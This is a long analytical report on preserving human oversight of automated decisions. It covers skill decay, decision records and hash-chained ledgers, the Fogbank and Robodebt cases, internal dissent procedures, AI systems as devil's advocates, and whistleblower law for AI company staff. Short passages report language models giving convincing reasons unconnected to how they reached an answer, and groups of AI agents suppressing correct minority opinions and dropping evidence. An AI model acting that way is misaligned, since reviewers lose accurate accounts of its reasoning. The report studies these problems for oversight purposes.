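Practice takes time, and some skills are no longer worth practicing. Few adults do long division by hand, which does little harm because calculators are almost always right and easy to replace.

A useful test for whether to keep a skill is whether anyone would need it to detect or survive a failure of the system. A nurse using a calculator may leave out a decimal point and get a drug dose ten times too high. To notice the error, she needs to know roughly what a normal dose is, but she does not need long division. Shen and Tamkin made a similar distinction when they left code-writing questions out of their quiz. A programmer can easily look up syntax, but has to understand the code to see that it does the wrong thing.

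In colonoscopy, doctors need to stay skilled at spotting growths mainly because the AI can miss them. When it does, it marks nothing on the screen, and the patient depends on the doctor to see the growth. Equipment failure is a weaker reason, since most patients can wait for another appointment.

The test does not require people to keep every skill at its old level. Suppose AI raises adenoma detection by eight percentage points when doctors use it, as in the pooled trials, and lowers their unaided detection by six, as in Poland. A hospital would find adenomas in more patients than it did before AI if it used AI in more than 43% of colonoscopies. However, Budzyń and colleagues raise the possibility that doctors in some trials had already lost skill through using AI, which would exaggerate its benefit. If the true gain over their original performance were only two points, the hospital would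 have to use AI in more than 75% of colonoscopies.

Another machine might also do the checking. If a separate system catches errors more reliably than people do, and shutting down is safe, most users could stop maintaining the skill. Someone would still need to be able to tell whether the checking system worked, but a small team of specialists might be enough.

One skill may depend on another, which makes it harder to preserve. The programmers without AI probably became better at debugging because they had written code that failed. Fournel and colleagues similarly warn that doctors may learn by doing some of the time-consuming tasks that developers want to automate. An employer that wants people who can find errors may therefore have to let beginners do work that a machine could do faster, even if they never do it again once qualified.

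More people need to keep a skill when someone may have to use it quickly. Both pilots on an aircraft must be able to fly it by hand, because nobody else can reach the controls. If payroll software fails, a company usually has days to find one person who knows how to calculate the wages.

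## Keeping a record of decisions and the reasons for them

Even a skilled supervisor may not know why a predecessor overrode an AI system last spring, or why an alarm sounds at one score and not another. Supervisors cannot learn these reasons by doing the work, so someone must have written them down or still be there to explain them.

The lawsuit over who really made NaviHealth's coverage decisions depends partly on what the physician looked at and why they agreed with the estimate. A database entry showing only that a physician ended a patient's coverage would not settle the question.

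### Activity logs and decision records

An activity log lists what happened and when, while a decision record gives the reasons. Suppose a hospital's software warns that a patient has sepsis. The log might show that the model gave a risk score of 81% and proposed urgent fluids, and that a physician cancelled the order 12 minutes later. The decision record would add that the patient was on dialysis and could not tolerate so much fluid, and that a colleague had disagreed and wanted to give a smaller dose at once.

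Anyone who wants to correct the system later needs

- the input and the version of the model, so that engineers can run a new version on the old case;
- the machine's proposal and the person's decision, which together show where the two differed;
- the reasons for the decision;
- the names of those who disagreed, and what they would have done instead.

A record of decisions is hard to interpret without the reasons for them. If physicians cancelled 40 orders in a month, the alerts may be poor or the staff may be ignoring good ones. If 25 of the 40 recorded reasons mention dialysis, the hospital knows what to investigate. A developer who trains the next model on the overrides alone would teach it the physicians' mistakes along with their corrections.

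Writing down reasons takes time, but an organisation doesn't need to do it for every case. At Northwell, a short note on each disagreement between a radiologist and the AI tool would have meant about 715 notes in 18 months. Recording reasons for a random sample of agreements would also make sense, since a reviewer and a machine can make the same mistake.

The recorded reason for a decision may not be the real one. A nurse who overrides an alert on a hunch may write down a reason that is easier to defend, especially if her manager reads the notes. Recording the reason before anyone knows the outcome at least prevents hindsight from influencing it.

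### A model of organisational forgetting

Researchers who study how companies learn often use a simple equation:

*K*(*t*) = *λK*(*t* − 1) + *q*(*t*)

*K* is the organisation's stock of usable knowledge, *λ* is the share of that stock it retains from one period to the next, and *q* is the experience it gains in the current period. If *λ* is 0.9 a month and the organisation gains no new experience, 28% of its knowledge (0.9¹²) remains after a year.

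If *q* stays constant, the stock settles at *q*/(1 − *λ*), where gains and losses balance. With a *λ* of 0.9, that is ten months' worth of experience. If an AI system starts handling half the cases and staff learn nothing from them, *q* halves, and *K* eventually halves too. The organisation could make up for this by raising *λ* to 0.95. Good records might help raise *λ*, but the equation cannot show whether they would.

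Darr, Argote and Epple (1995), in *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations*, studied 36 pizza stores in Pennsylvania using a year and a half of weekly data. Unit costs fell as the stores gained experience, but the knowledge behind the savings depreciated rapidly. It spread between stores with the same owner but not between stores with different owners, although all 36 were franchises of one corporation.

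Estimates of *λ* vary widely, even for similar work. *The Organisational Forgetting Curve* quotes Hidalgo's summary of research on shipbuilding. A 1990 study estimated that 15% to 25% of knowledge was lost each month, which would leave between 3% and 14% after a year. Peter Thompson later controlled for other factors and put the monthly loss at 3% to 6%, which would leave between 48% and 69%.

Organisations forget partly because people lose skills they don't use and partly because experienced people leave. David and Brachet (2011), in *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, separated these causes by following individual paramedics in Mississippi ambulance companies between 1991 and 2005. Staff turnover contributed twice as much to forgetting as skill decay. In the simplest version of their model, if a company keeps 90% of the experience of someone who stays, it keeps only 70%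 of the experience of someone who leaves.

David and Brachet argue that failing to record experience makes both losses worse, because existing staff have nothing to refresh their memories and newcomers cannot draw on what others learned. That is plausible, but their data cover ambulance runs, not the quality of records. The evidence on turnover is also mixed. López and Suñé report in *Turnover-induced Forgetting* that the pizza study could not link forgetting to staff turnover. Their own study of a salt-cod processing line found that productivity fell when the company brought in inexperienced workers, which diluted its knowledge even though the permanent staff stayed.

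These studies infer knowledge from costs, output or performance in practical work. Knowing why a hospital chose an alert threshold is different because it doesn't depend on practice, but the hospital can lose that knowledge in a day if the only person who has it resigns.

### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material used in some American nuclear warheads. The government decided in the early 1990s to stop making it and dismantled the production plant. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the warheads, needed more to refurbish the W76, a submarine-launched warhead. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's audit office, the agency no longer knew how to make it, because it had kept few records of the process in the 1980s and almost all the experts had retired or left.

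Staff reconstructed the process from historical records and built a new plant, but the material came out too pure. TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, which draws on an article in a Los Alamos National Laboratory journal, explains that the old material had needed an impurity to work. NNSA had to revise the process to put the impurity back.

A fuller description of the original process might not have prevented this, since the original makers did not know the impurity's role and so could not have written it down. Measurements of the old batches might have been more useful. For the same reason, an organisation that uses AI should keep the inputs and outputs as well as people's explanations, which may leave out something that nobody yet realises is important.

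NNSA disputed GAO's account. In answers reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it denied having lost the recipe and said that any new production line for such a complex material would run into problems. It conceded that the task was harder because experienced staff had left.

The programme ran a year late and $69 million over budget, only partly because of missing records. NNSA spent $22 million fixing production, $23 million developing a substitute and $24 million keeping an assembly plant ready while it waited. GAO also blamed poor management. The new plant opened about a year late, almost exactly the programme's own delay, and NNSA had made too little use of a small pilot plant that could have revealed problems earlier.

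NNSA's report on refurbishing an earlier warhead warned against assuming that "we did it before so we can do it again". Yet NNSA had dropped the idea of a substitute for Fogbank in 2000, partly because it was confident that it could make the material again. GAO criticised it for failing to apply the earlier programme's lessons.

Another part of the weapons programme kept much better records. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) reports that workers at the now-closed Rocky Flats plant documented every step in making thousands of plutonium warhead cores, and that the laboratory still uses those documents to make decisions. This is the laboratory's own account and doesn't measure the benefit, but it shows that detailed records can remain useful for decades after a plant closes.

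### What the EU requires organisations to log

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can trace risks and monitor the system in use. Providers and the organisations that use these systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months. For remote biometric identification, the log must also record who verified each match. These rules start to apply in December 2027 and August 2028, the same dates as the Act's oversight duties.

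These rules for activity logs do not require reviewers to record why they accepted or rejected an output, or to note a colleague's objection. Six months is also short compared with many disputes, such as Frances Walter's, which lasted more than a year.

Seck argues that a trail assembled from logs afterwards is inadequate for institutional decisions, because it shows what the system did but not its reasoning. He points to the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals and requires them to document the clinical reasoning behind a diagnosis or treatment.

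### Records made during the decision

Seck's Cognitive Core therefore records every step in a ledger as it works. The entries include the evidence retrieved, each challenge to a recommendation and the level of human review assigned to the case.

The software protects the ledger with a hash chain. It calculates a short code, called a hash, from the contents of each entry and the hash of the entry before it. If somebody later alters an entry, its hash no longer matches the one used in the next entry, and an auditor can see where the chain breaks. A person who controls the whole ledger could hide a change by recalculating the hashes from that entry onward, so somebody outside the organisation should hold a copy of the latest hash.

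A hash chain shows whether anyone has changed the text, but not whether the text was true. A language model, like a person, can produce a convincing reason that had little to do with how it reached its answer. Seck's ledger is more reliable evidence of which documents the system retrieved and which rules it checked than of why the model preferred one outcome.

The ledger may also preserve disagreements that a reviewer would not see in the final answer. Seck cites a study by Gu and colleagues in which groups of AI agents discussed diagnoses for 3,600 medical cases. Depending on the dataset, the groups suppressed a correct minority opinion in 24% to 38% of cases. Their conclusions also sometimes left out evidence that an agent had mentioned early on.

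Software teams use a simpler format for their own choices, the architecture decision record, which the programmer Michael Nygard popularised in 2011. Each record describes one decision in a page or two, along with the circumstances and the consequences the team expects. If the team changes its mind, it writes a new record and marks the old one as superseded, so a newcomer can follow the change.

This format would suit decisions that affect many cases, such as where to set the threshold for a sepsis alert. A hospital could record that it chose 80% because a lower threshold had produced too many false alarms, that the cancer ward had objected, and that it would reconsider if the system missed a certain number of cases. Three years later, a new manager could check whether those reasons still held.

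Even well-explained records of overrides will not help an organisation learn unless people read and discuss them. Herrmann, drawing on cases in which companies used AI to predict when machines would need maintenance, describes organisational learning as a joint activity. Specialists interpret the AI's output together, adapt their workflows and refine the rules.

### Doubts that may never reach the record

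AI systems now write some records. In medicine, software can listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note for the doctor to approve. Delacroix (2026), in *In-Between Spaces*, argues that this can cause a loss even when the draft has no mistakes.

She gives the example of a GP with two minutes left in a consultation. The patient has a small bruise and has said something about her husband in the middle of a sentence about something else. Writing this down might protect the patient, but it might also endanger her or begin a process that ends with her children in care. The GP needs to keep the question open for a while rather than get a probability, and to discuss it with a colleague, who might ask her to "tell me what she actually said".

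Delacroix distinguishes this from uncertainty caused by missing information. Whether a cough is bacterial is a factual question that more data could settle, so a probability describes the doubt well. But the bruise and the remark have more than one legitimate reading, and the GP's duties to her patient conflict. A confidence score would make the matter look settled and could narrow her attention when she should widen it.

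Professionals often sense that something is wrong before they can say what. Delacroix thinks that they turn this unease into arguments by talking in "in-between spaces", such as case conferences or the corridor after a bad outcome, and that these conversations gradually change a profession's norms. An AI-drafted note can weaken this process by removing the hedge that would have shown a doubt, and by giving colleagues one less reason to talk, because the record already states what happened.

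The strong part of this argument is that software drafting a note from a recording cannot include a suspicion the doctor never voiced. An auditor could compare every sentence of the note with the recording and find nothing wrong. The doctor would have to add the suspicion herself, to a draft that already looks complete.

Doctors left doubts out of handwritten notes too, because they lacked time or because patients and lawyers might read them. An AI draft might preserve the patient's exact words for colleagues who need them later. If the software saves time, doctors could use some of it to talk to one another, unless their employer fills it with more appointments.

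The available evidence doesn't settle this question. Trials of AI-written clinical notes have mostly measured time, burnout and accuracy, and notes could do well on all three while leaving out a doctor's early doubts. Delacroix says that nothing currently detects the erosion she describes. Researchers could look for it by asking doctors straight after a consultation what they were unsure about, then checking how many of those doubts appear in AI-drafted and doctor-written notes. They could also count how often doctors discuss uncertain cases with colleagues before and after a clinic adopts the software.

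Delacroix wants the community of professionals to keep refining how its tools express doubt, and she sees procurement as the way to do this in primary care. A health service could, for instance, buy only software that leaves a space for unresolved concerns and doesn't rewrite what the doctor puts there. The service would have to decide who may read these notes, since a note about the bruise could be dangerous if the husband saw it.

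### The missing trial

No trial has shown that better decision records improve people's oversight of AI. The nearest support is indirect and comes from the heart-sound trial, where the record of each physician's first answer helped researchers diagnose a problem afterwards but did not help the physicians catch it.

A hospital group could test this directly by randomly assigning some wards to record reasons and disagreements and discuss them monthly, while the others kept only the usual logs. Researchers could then put a known fault into a copy of the system that did not affect patients, and compare how long each group took to find it. They would also need to count the hours spent on writing and meetings, because staff might have found the fault just as quickly by using that time to examine more cases.

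## Disagreement inside organisations that use automated decisions

Officials in Australia and the Netherlands warned in writing that their departments were making unlawful decisions about benefits. The departments kept the warnings on file and continued making the decisions for years. Nobody with the power to stop the decisions had a duty to answer the warnings.

### How Robodebt raised debts

Under Robodebt, the Australian welfare debt scheme, the Department of Human Services compared the income people had declared each fortnight with their employers' annual returns to the tax office. If someone did not explain a difference, software spread the annual figure evenly over the fortnights and raised a debt.

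Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in six months of work and claimed benefits for the other six months, when she earned nothing. Averaging her income over the year gives A$1,000 a fortnight. She therefore seems to have hidden A$13,000 of income while on benefits, although she declared everything correctly.

A Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, reported on the scheme in 2023. According to its overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), compliance officers had previously reviewed about 20,000 files a year, contacting the person and, if necessary, the employer. From September 2016, the department sent 20,000 notifications a week and left the compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the Commission's view that removing "the human element" was a key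 factor in the harm.

### Who objected to Robodebt

The first objections came before the scheme began. Social Services, a separate department, was responsible for benefits law, which required officials to use a person's actual fortnightly income. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) quotes one of its policy officials calling the method "flawed" in November 2014. The department's lawyers also advised that averaging might be inconsistent with the law. In Human Services' own analysis that year, more than 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the manually calculated amount, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023).

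In January 2015, Social Services sent its objections to Human Services. Mark Withnell, a general manager there, forwarded them to two colleagues with the instruction "DO NOT FORWARD" and removed the references to averaging from a draft briefing. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) concluded that he then deliberately misled Social Services officials by telling them that the scheme would not involve averaging, which gave them reason to think their objections had succeeded. In March, Cabinet ministers approved a proposal that did not mention averaging and said no new law was needed.

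Later objections came from other directions:

| Date | Who objected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 to early 2017 | Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told her supervisor, a help desk, two more senior managers and finally the head of Human Services, Kathryn Campbell | The Royal Commission found that Campbell failed to engage with her concerns |
| From March 2017 | Members of an independent tribunal ruled that averaging could not prove a debt | Human Services corrected the individual cases, did not appeal and kept using the method |
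| 2018 | Kristin Lumley, an assistant director at Social Services, asked for outside legal advice | Managers first refused. A law firm later advised in a draft that averaging was unlawful, but nobody finalised the draft or acted on it |
| 2019 | Two welfare recipients took the government to court | The government conceded that averaging alone could not establish a debt, and stopped using it that way in November |

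Taylor wrote that staff were "being asked to commit a fraudulent act". The Canberra Times reports that she retired in mid-2017, after her warnings went unheeded.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government departments, could have ended the scheme in 2017. Social Services first withheld the 2014 legal advice from him, then gave it to him with the false explanation that Human Services had since changed the process. He reported that the system accurately captured the legal requirements, and ministers cited his report in response to critics for the next two years.

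### What ignoring the objections cost

The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off another A$1.75 billion in debts. The scheme was supposed to save A$4.8 billion, but the Attorney-General's Department's summary puts its net cost at A$565 million. That figure excludes the A$475 million in further compensation that a court approved in June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The Royal Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide, and was confident that there had been other such deaths.

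Investigators disagreed about who was to blame. The Royal Commission concluded that Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled. In February 2015 he had signed a briefing that said the scheme needed new legislation, but he did not ask why the March proposal said the opposite. The National Anti-Corruption Commission cleared him of corruption, reasoning that a minister presenting 51 proposals in a few weeks would naturally rely on the Department of Finance's summaries for Cabinet. It also cleared Campbell, but found that Withnell had engaged in corrupt conduct, as had Serena Wilson, a Social Services official who had misled the Ombudsman.

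The two inquiries partly addressed different questions, since incompetence and poor judgement are not corruption. A separate disciplinary process, described in the Australian Public Service Commission's *Executive summary*, found that 12 current and former officials had breached the public service's code of conduct 97 times. Only the four still in the service could receive sanctions, which ranged from reprimands to demotions.

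### The Dutch memo

In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded that they repay large sums. It used a risk-scoring algorithm to choose some applications for checking. But the best-known internal warning was about decisions by a team of officials. In an investigation called CAF 11, they had stopped payments to about 300 families who used a childminding agency in Eindhoven.

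In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal specialist responsible for keeping the benefits service within the law, wrote a memo about the case. According to Nextens, a Dutch tax publisher, she summarised critical rulings by the country's highest administrative court. She also pointed out that officials had stopped payments on the wrong legal grounds and left some parents' objections unanswered for more than two years. She advised the service to compensate the parents.

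Her managers' decision is still unclear. A working group considered compensation, but it apparently kept no notes and rarely reported to senior management. PwC's *Reconstructie en tijdlijn van het 'memo Palmen'* (2021), a government-commissioned investigation, quotes a 2020 comment by an official who understood that the service had rejected the proposal. The chair of a later debate in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, recalled that the memo came to light only during a parliamentary inquiry in 2020. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021, and compensation has since cost billions of euros.

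In a letter published in the Tweede Kamer's *Parlementaire ondervraging kinderopvangtoeslag* (2022), the responsible junior minister agreed that much misery could have been avoided if officials had done more about the memo in 2017. That is probably right, but the memo covered only one investigation, so officials would also have had to notice that they were treating other parents the same way. The National Ombudsman also publicly recommended compensation for the CAF 11 parents in August 2017, but the parents still had to wait until late 2019.

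### A right to override and a right to an answer

A right to override lets a worker reject a system's output and protects her from punishment if she acted in good faith and was wrong. Her employer can still correct the mistake or retrain her. American aviation rules similarly let the pilot in command break any flight rule in an emergency, as far as the emergency requires, but the pilot must explain the decision in writing if the regulator asks.

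Taylor needed such a right because she believed the process required staff to ignore evidence that no debt existed. The right would not have helped the many people whose debts the software raised before any officer had looked at their files. To help them, someone had to object to the method itself.

An objection to a method needs an answer from someone who can change the method. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommended that the two departments finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why they had not. Lumley's department received a draft in August 2018. Under that rule, it would have had to decide whether to finalise the advice by mid-November, a year before the government stopped averaging. Mulgan (2024), in *Ten lessons for public servants from Robodebt*, places much of the responsibility on heads of legal divisions who did not pass on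 their staff's doubts. A deadline would have made it harder for them to keep those doubts to themselves.

A written answer can also be evasive or false, as the Ombudsman's experience showed. Whoever answers should therefore have to address the objector's reasons, and the objector should see the reply. If Withnell had been required to explain in writing how the scheme would calculate debts without averaging, the Social Services officials could have checked his explanation.

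### Recording dissent and going outside

Dissent recorded beside a decision reaches the people making it. The Royal Commission recommended attaching any legal advice on the need for new legislation to the proposal that ministers receive. This would work whichever inquiry was right about Morrison, because a busy minister would no longer have to remember an earlier briefing, and one who preferred not to ask would find it harder to claim ignorance. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reported that the government had adopted this change by February 2026.

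If everyone in the chain of command wants a project to continue, objectors also need a route outside that chain. Robodebt had several, including the Ombudsman and the tribunal, but Human Services controlled much of what these bodies could see or achieve. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so few people knew that its members kept rejecting the same method. The Royal Commission recommended publishing significant decisions and giving officials a legal duty to help the Ombudsman. The courts were also slow to settle whether the method was lawful, because the department recalculated the first claimant's debt, hoping to end her case without a ruling.

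### Three American systems

Three American agencies have had formal procedures for internal disagreement for decades. These procedures were not designed for automated decisions, but they show what happens when an employer promises to listen to staff who disagree.

| Agency | What an objector can do | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| State Department | Send a message through the Dissent Channel, which is for disagreements about foreign policy | The policy planning staff, normally within 30 to 60 working days |
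| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | File a "differing professional opinion" and appeal if it fails | A senior manager, after a review by a panel that includes someone from a list the objector proposed |
| NASA | Register a formal dissent and take it to successively higher levels, up to the head of the agency | Managers and a separate line of technical authorities |

The State Department created its dissent channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War. Diplomats have usually sent only a handful of messages a year, and it is hard to tell how often the messages changed policy. One of the earliest came from Archer Blood, the American consul in Dhaka, and his colleagues, who protested against their government's silence over mass killings by the Pakistani army. The policy did not change, and Blood lost his post. In July 2021, 23 staff at the embassy in Kabul warned that the Afghan government could collapse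 soon after American troops left, and urged a faster evacuation. The Secretary of State said he read their message and took it into account, but Kabul fell a month later.

The rules forbid reprisals but did not prevent public hostility. When about 1,000 diplomats signed a dissent against President Trump's travel ban in 2017, his press secretary told them to support the programme or leave.

The nuclear regulator's procedure gives the objector more influence over who hears the case. In 2013 Michael Peck, a former chief inspector at the Diablo Canyon power plant in California, argued that the plant should close until its owner proved it could survive an earthquake on newly studied faults. A panel disagreed, and he lost his appeal in 2014. He received a reasoned answer, and outsiders could eventually read the record of the dispute. But the panel and the people who decided the appeal all belonged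 to the agency he was criticising. In 2016, seven of the regulator's engineers petitioned for action on an electrical design flaw through a process open to any member of the public.

NASA strengthened its rules on disagreement after the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, killing seven astronauts. Foam had struck the wing during launch, and engineers wanted images of the damage, but managers did not obtain them. One engineer, Rodney Rocha, drafted an email calling that decision "bordering on irresponsible" and never sent it. The accident investigators recommended a technical authority independent of the managers responsible for cost and schedule. Under the rules NASA later adopted, staff can disagree but support a decision, or disagree and ask a higher level to reconsider. If they ask for this, both sides set out the facts and their positions in writing, and the decision goes into the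 project's records.

In 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety opposed launching the shuttle Discovery because of a remaining foam hazard. The head of the agency overruled them. They put their reasons on record but did not appeal, since the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery returned safely, but that does not prove them wrong, because a launch with a 2% chance of disaster will usually succeed. The case shows that an organisation can record a serious objection from senior people and still make a decision on time.

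### How often objectors suffer

Reprisals are hard to measure. A manager can give an objector dull work or a slightly worse appraisal without mentioning the objection, and an employee may blame her objection for a poor appraisal she deserved.

In a 2010 survey by the US Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, about a third of those who thought others had identified them as the source of a report of wrongdoing said they had experienced reprisals or threats, roughly the same share as in 1992. Reporting wrongdoing may anger managers more than a technical disagreement does. The survey also could not count reprisals that people avoided by staying silent.

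Fear can suppress dissent even when no one is punished. According to SBS, the disciplinary inquiry into Robodebt found that senior leaders at Human Services were intimidating and that managers there often saw criticism as delaying government policy. Staff in that position could easily conclude that objecting was unwise, so a low number of formal objections is poor evidence that they agree. An employer would learn more from an anonymous survey asking whether staff have held back a concern in the past year.

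### Genuine dissent and devil's advocates

An organisation that cannot rely on people to object can appoint a devil's advocate, someone whose job is to argue against the preferred choice. In experiments published in 2001, the Berkeley psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared assigned advocates with people who sincerely held a minority view. Groups with a sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than groups with any of the three kinds of advocate tested. In a related experiment, an assigned advocate prompted people to think of more arguments for what they already believed.

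This is probably because people treat a devil's advocate as someone playing a part. They can answer her arguments without wondering whether they themselves are wrong, and she has no reason to persist after the exercise ends. A sincere dissenter makes the others consider why a reasonable colleague disagrees with them.

Assigned dissent still has some value. Charles Schwenk's 1990 review of experiments found that people made better decisions after a devil's advocate had criticised an expert's recommendation than when they received the recommendation alone. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2002) found that groups were less biased towards seeking information that supported their views when their members really disagreed, and that a devil's advocate reduced this bias less than real disagreement did. So an employer with no dissenters might gain from appointing a devil's advocate, but would lose by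 using one to replace people who already disagree.

### AI systems as dissenters

A language model has no promotion at stake, so it can play devil's advocate in every meeting. Wang and Kuang argue that if software routinely raises disagreements, no team member has to face the social consequences of doing so. Their paper proposes the idea but does not test it.

Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) studied groups that made decisions with advice from one AI model while a second, a language model, generated objections. They found some evidence that groups relied on the advice more appropriately when the objections were to that advice. The language model usually added little to how much work people felt they were doing. In an experiment by Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), 48 people worked in groups of three "senior" members and one "junior". AI-generated counterarguments made participants, particularly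 the juniors, more satisfied with the discussion and the result. But satisfaction is weak evidence that the juniors voiced doubts they would otherwise have kept to themselves, or that the groups made better decisions.

The same software could give people an excuse to stay silent. A junior official may think that the machine has covered the objections, or that hers must be weak if the machine did not raise it. A little arithmetic shows how this could outweigh the benefit. Suppose five people each notice a fault and each has a 20% chance of mentioning it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one speaks is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Now add a machine that raises 30% of such faults:

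| Each person's chance of speaking once the machine is present | Chance that someone or something raises the fault |
|---|---|
| 25% | 83% |
| 20% | 77% |
| 10% | 59% |

An AI dissenter helps a group a lot if it makes members a little more willing to speak up, but the group does worse than it would without one if it halves their willingness. Experiments so far do not show which effect is stronger in workplaces where people use the same software every week. Researchers could test this by giving some members of each group private evidence of a fault and counting how many mention it with and without an AI dissenter.

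Asking people to submit their doubts before they see the machine's would reduce the risk, much as answer-first designs do for diagnoses. Somebody must also decide what the machine may challenge. Wang and Kuang ask whether an AI is already interpreting the evidence when it chooses which debates a team has, and warn that whoever controls it can dominate the discussion. A manager could configure it to question a project's details but not its purpose.

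People may also find it harder to disagree with the automated system itself as they come to depend on it. In *AI governance beyond compliance*, Ravindra argues from his experience with accessibility and public systems that questioning a system's assumptions becomes socially harder once it works efficiently. An AI dissenter might help by showing that such questions are normal. But it would have done little about Robodebt, where people had already raised the decisive objection and the departments did not act on it.

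### Delay and poor performers

Managers reasonably worry that protected objections will slow everything down. Reviewing an objection is worthwhile when

*p* × *L* > *D*

where *p* is the chance that the objection is right and will change the decision, *L* is the loss this would prevent, and *D* is the cost of the review and any delay.

The law firm advising on Robodebt delivered its draft advice 34 days after officials instructed it. The government had expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, or about A$32 million in 34 days. A pause of that length before the launch would have been worthwhile if it had more than about a 6% chance of avoiding the scheme's A$565 million net cost, even if those savings had been lost completely. In practice, the pause would mostly have postponed them. But most objections concern much smaller losses, and an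 agency that stopped work for five weeks over each one would achieve little.

The response to an objection should be proportionate to its seriousness. A manager might settle a minor objection in a short note the same day, and only a claim that a system is unlawful or dangerous would justify a pause. Work can often continue during a review if its effects are reversible. An objector should need new evidence to reopen a finished review. Under these rules, managers can still reject an objection if they give their reasons.

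An employee who expects to be dismissed for poor work will sometimes file an objection to protect herself. She may also be right about the system, and the employer can deal with the two matters separately. Someone with no stake in the disputed project can decide whether the employer would have disciplined her anyway, using appraisals and other evidence from before she objected. The State Department's channel avoids some of these disputes by excluding personal grievances.

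Protecting employees who object will still slow some justified dismissals. To limit the delay, an employer can protect the act of objecting without guaranteeing the objector's job, and set a deadline for the independent check. It should also investigate when an employee's appraisals suddenly turn from good to bad after an objection, since a manager who wants to punish a critic may call her a poor performer.

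## Protection for AI company staff who raise safety concerns

AI company staff can learn of a danger months before anyone outside does. American law protects them mainly when they report illegal conduct to their employer or the government, but many of the risks that worry them involve no illegal conduct. An engineer who thinks a new model is poorly monitored may have no law to cite, whereas critics of Robodebt could cite a statute that their department was breaching.

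### Gaps in ordinary whistleblower law

The United States has no single whistleblower law. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), the federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only if a government employee makes them. Laws for private-sector workers generally cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as fraud against shareholders.

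Sayidali and colleagues, who want stronger protection, imagine an OpenAI employee who foresaw the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face and warned a government body. They think it is unclear whether the law would have protected her, because her warning would have concerned a model's abilities and a weak test environment, and the company might not yet have done anything illegal.

Contracts can also keep people quiet. When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, although refusing put at risk nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after journalists reported the terms.

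That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to

- stop using contracts that forbid criticism about risks;
- give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation;
- support a culture of open criticism;
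- not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The letter accepted that companies may protect their trade secrets. Its last request is the hardest to grant, because each employee would have to judge when the other channels had failed.

### What the laws cover

Some newer laws reach dangers that are not illegal, but they differ in whom they protect and who may receive a report.

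| Law | Who can use it | What they may report | To whom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk", or a breach of the Act | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, or colleagues with power to investigate | A lawsuit, with court orders and legal fees |
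| EU whistleblower directive, applied to the AI Act since August 2026 | Workers, contractors, former staff, job applicants and shareholders | Breaches of the AI Act, including acts that defeat its purpose | The employer, the authorities, or in some cases the public | Set by each country, but the employer has to prove that a dismissal was not retaliation |
| New York's general labour law | Employees, former employees and many independent contractors | Breaches of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A supervisor or a public body | Reinstatement, back pay and sometimes punitive damages |
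| Illinois's general whistleblower law | Employees | Breaches of law, or a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety | A manager or a public body | Reinstatement, back pay and limited extra damages |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, proposed | Employees and contractors, current or former | Breaches of federal law, failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, or security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, supervisors, or colleagues with power to act | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages |

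SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. That threshold is high enough to exclude an employee's concern that a model will break into several companies and do $20 million of damage.

*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed eligibility for whistleblower protection and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. Earlier drafts had also covered contractors and unpaid advisers. The final definition of who is covered leaves out an engineer on another team who discovers a danger by accident. California's general labour law still protects her if she reports a breach of the law to the government, including a breach of the new duties in SB 53. But she then has to identify a breach, and she may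 know only that something is dangerous.

The EU's rules also protect only reports about breaches of the law, but the AI Act makes more conduct illegal. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so failing to monitor a dangerous model could be a breach. In November 2025 the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises those developers, opened an encrypted channel for anonymous reports in any official EU language. An employee in San Francisco can use it, but a European court would struggle to help her if her American employer then dismissed her.

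According to Sayidali and colleagues, American states mostly protect only reports of illegal conduct, with New York as the exception. Illinois is also an exception, since it added a similar clause covering reports of danger in 2025. New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027, but an employee there who was dismissed for reporting a danger would still rely mainly on the state's general labour law.

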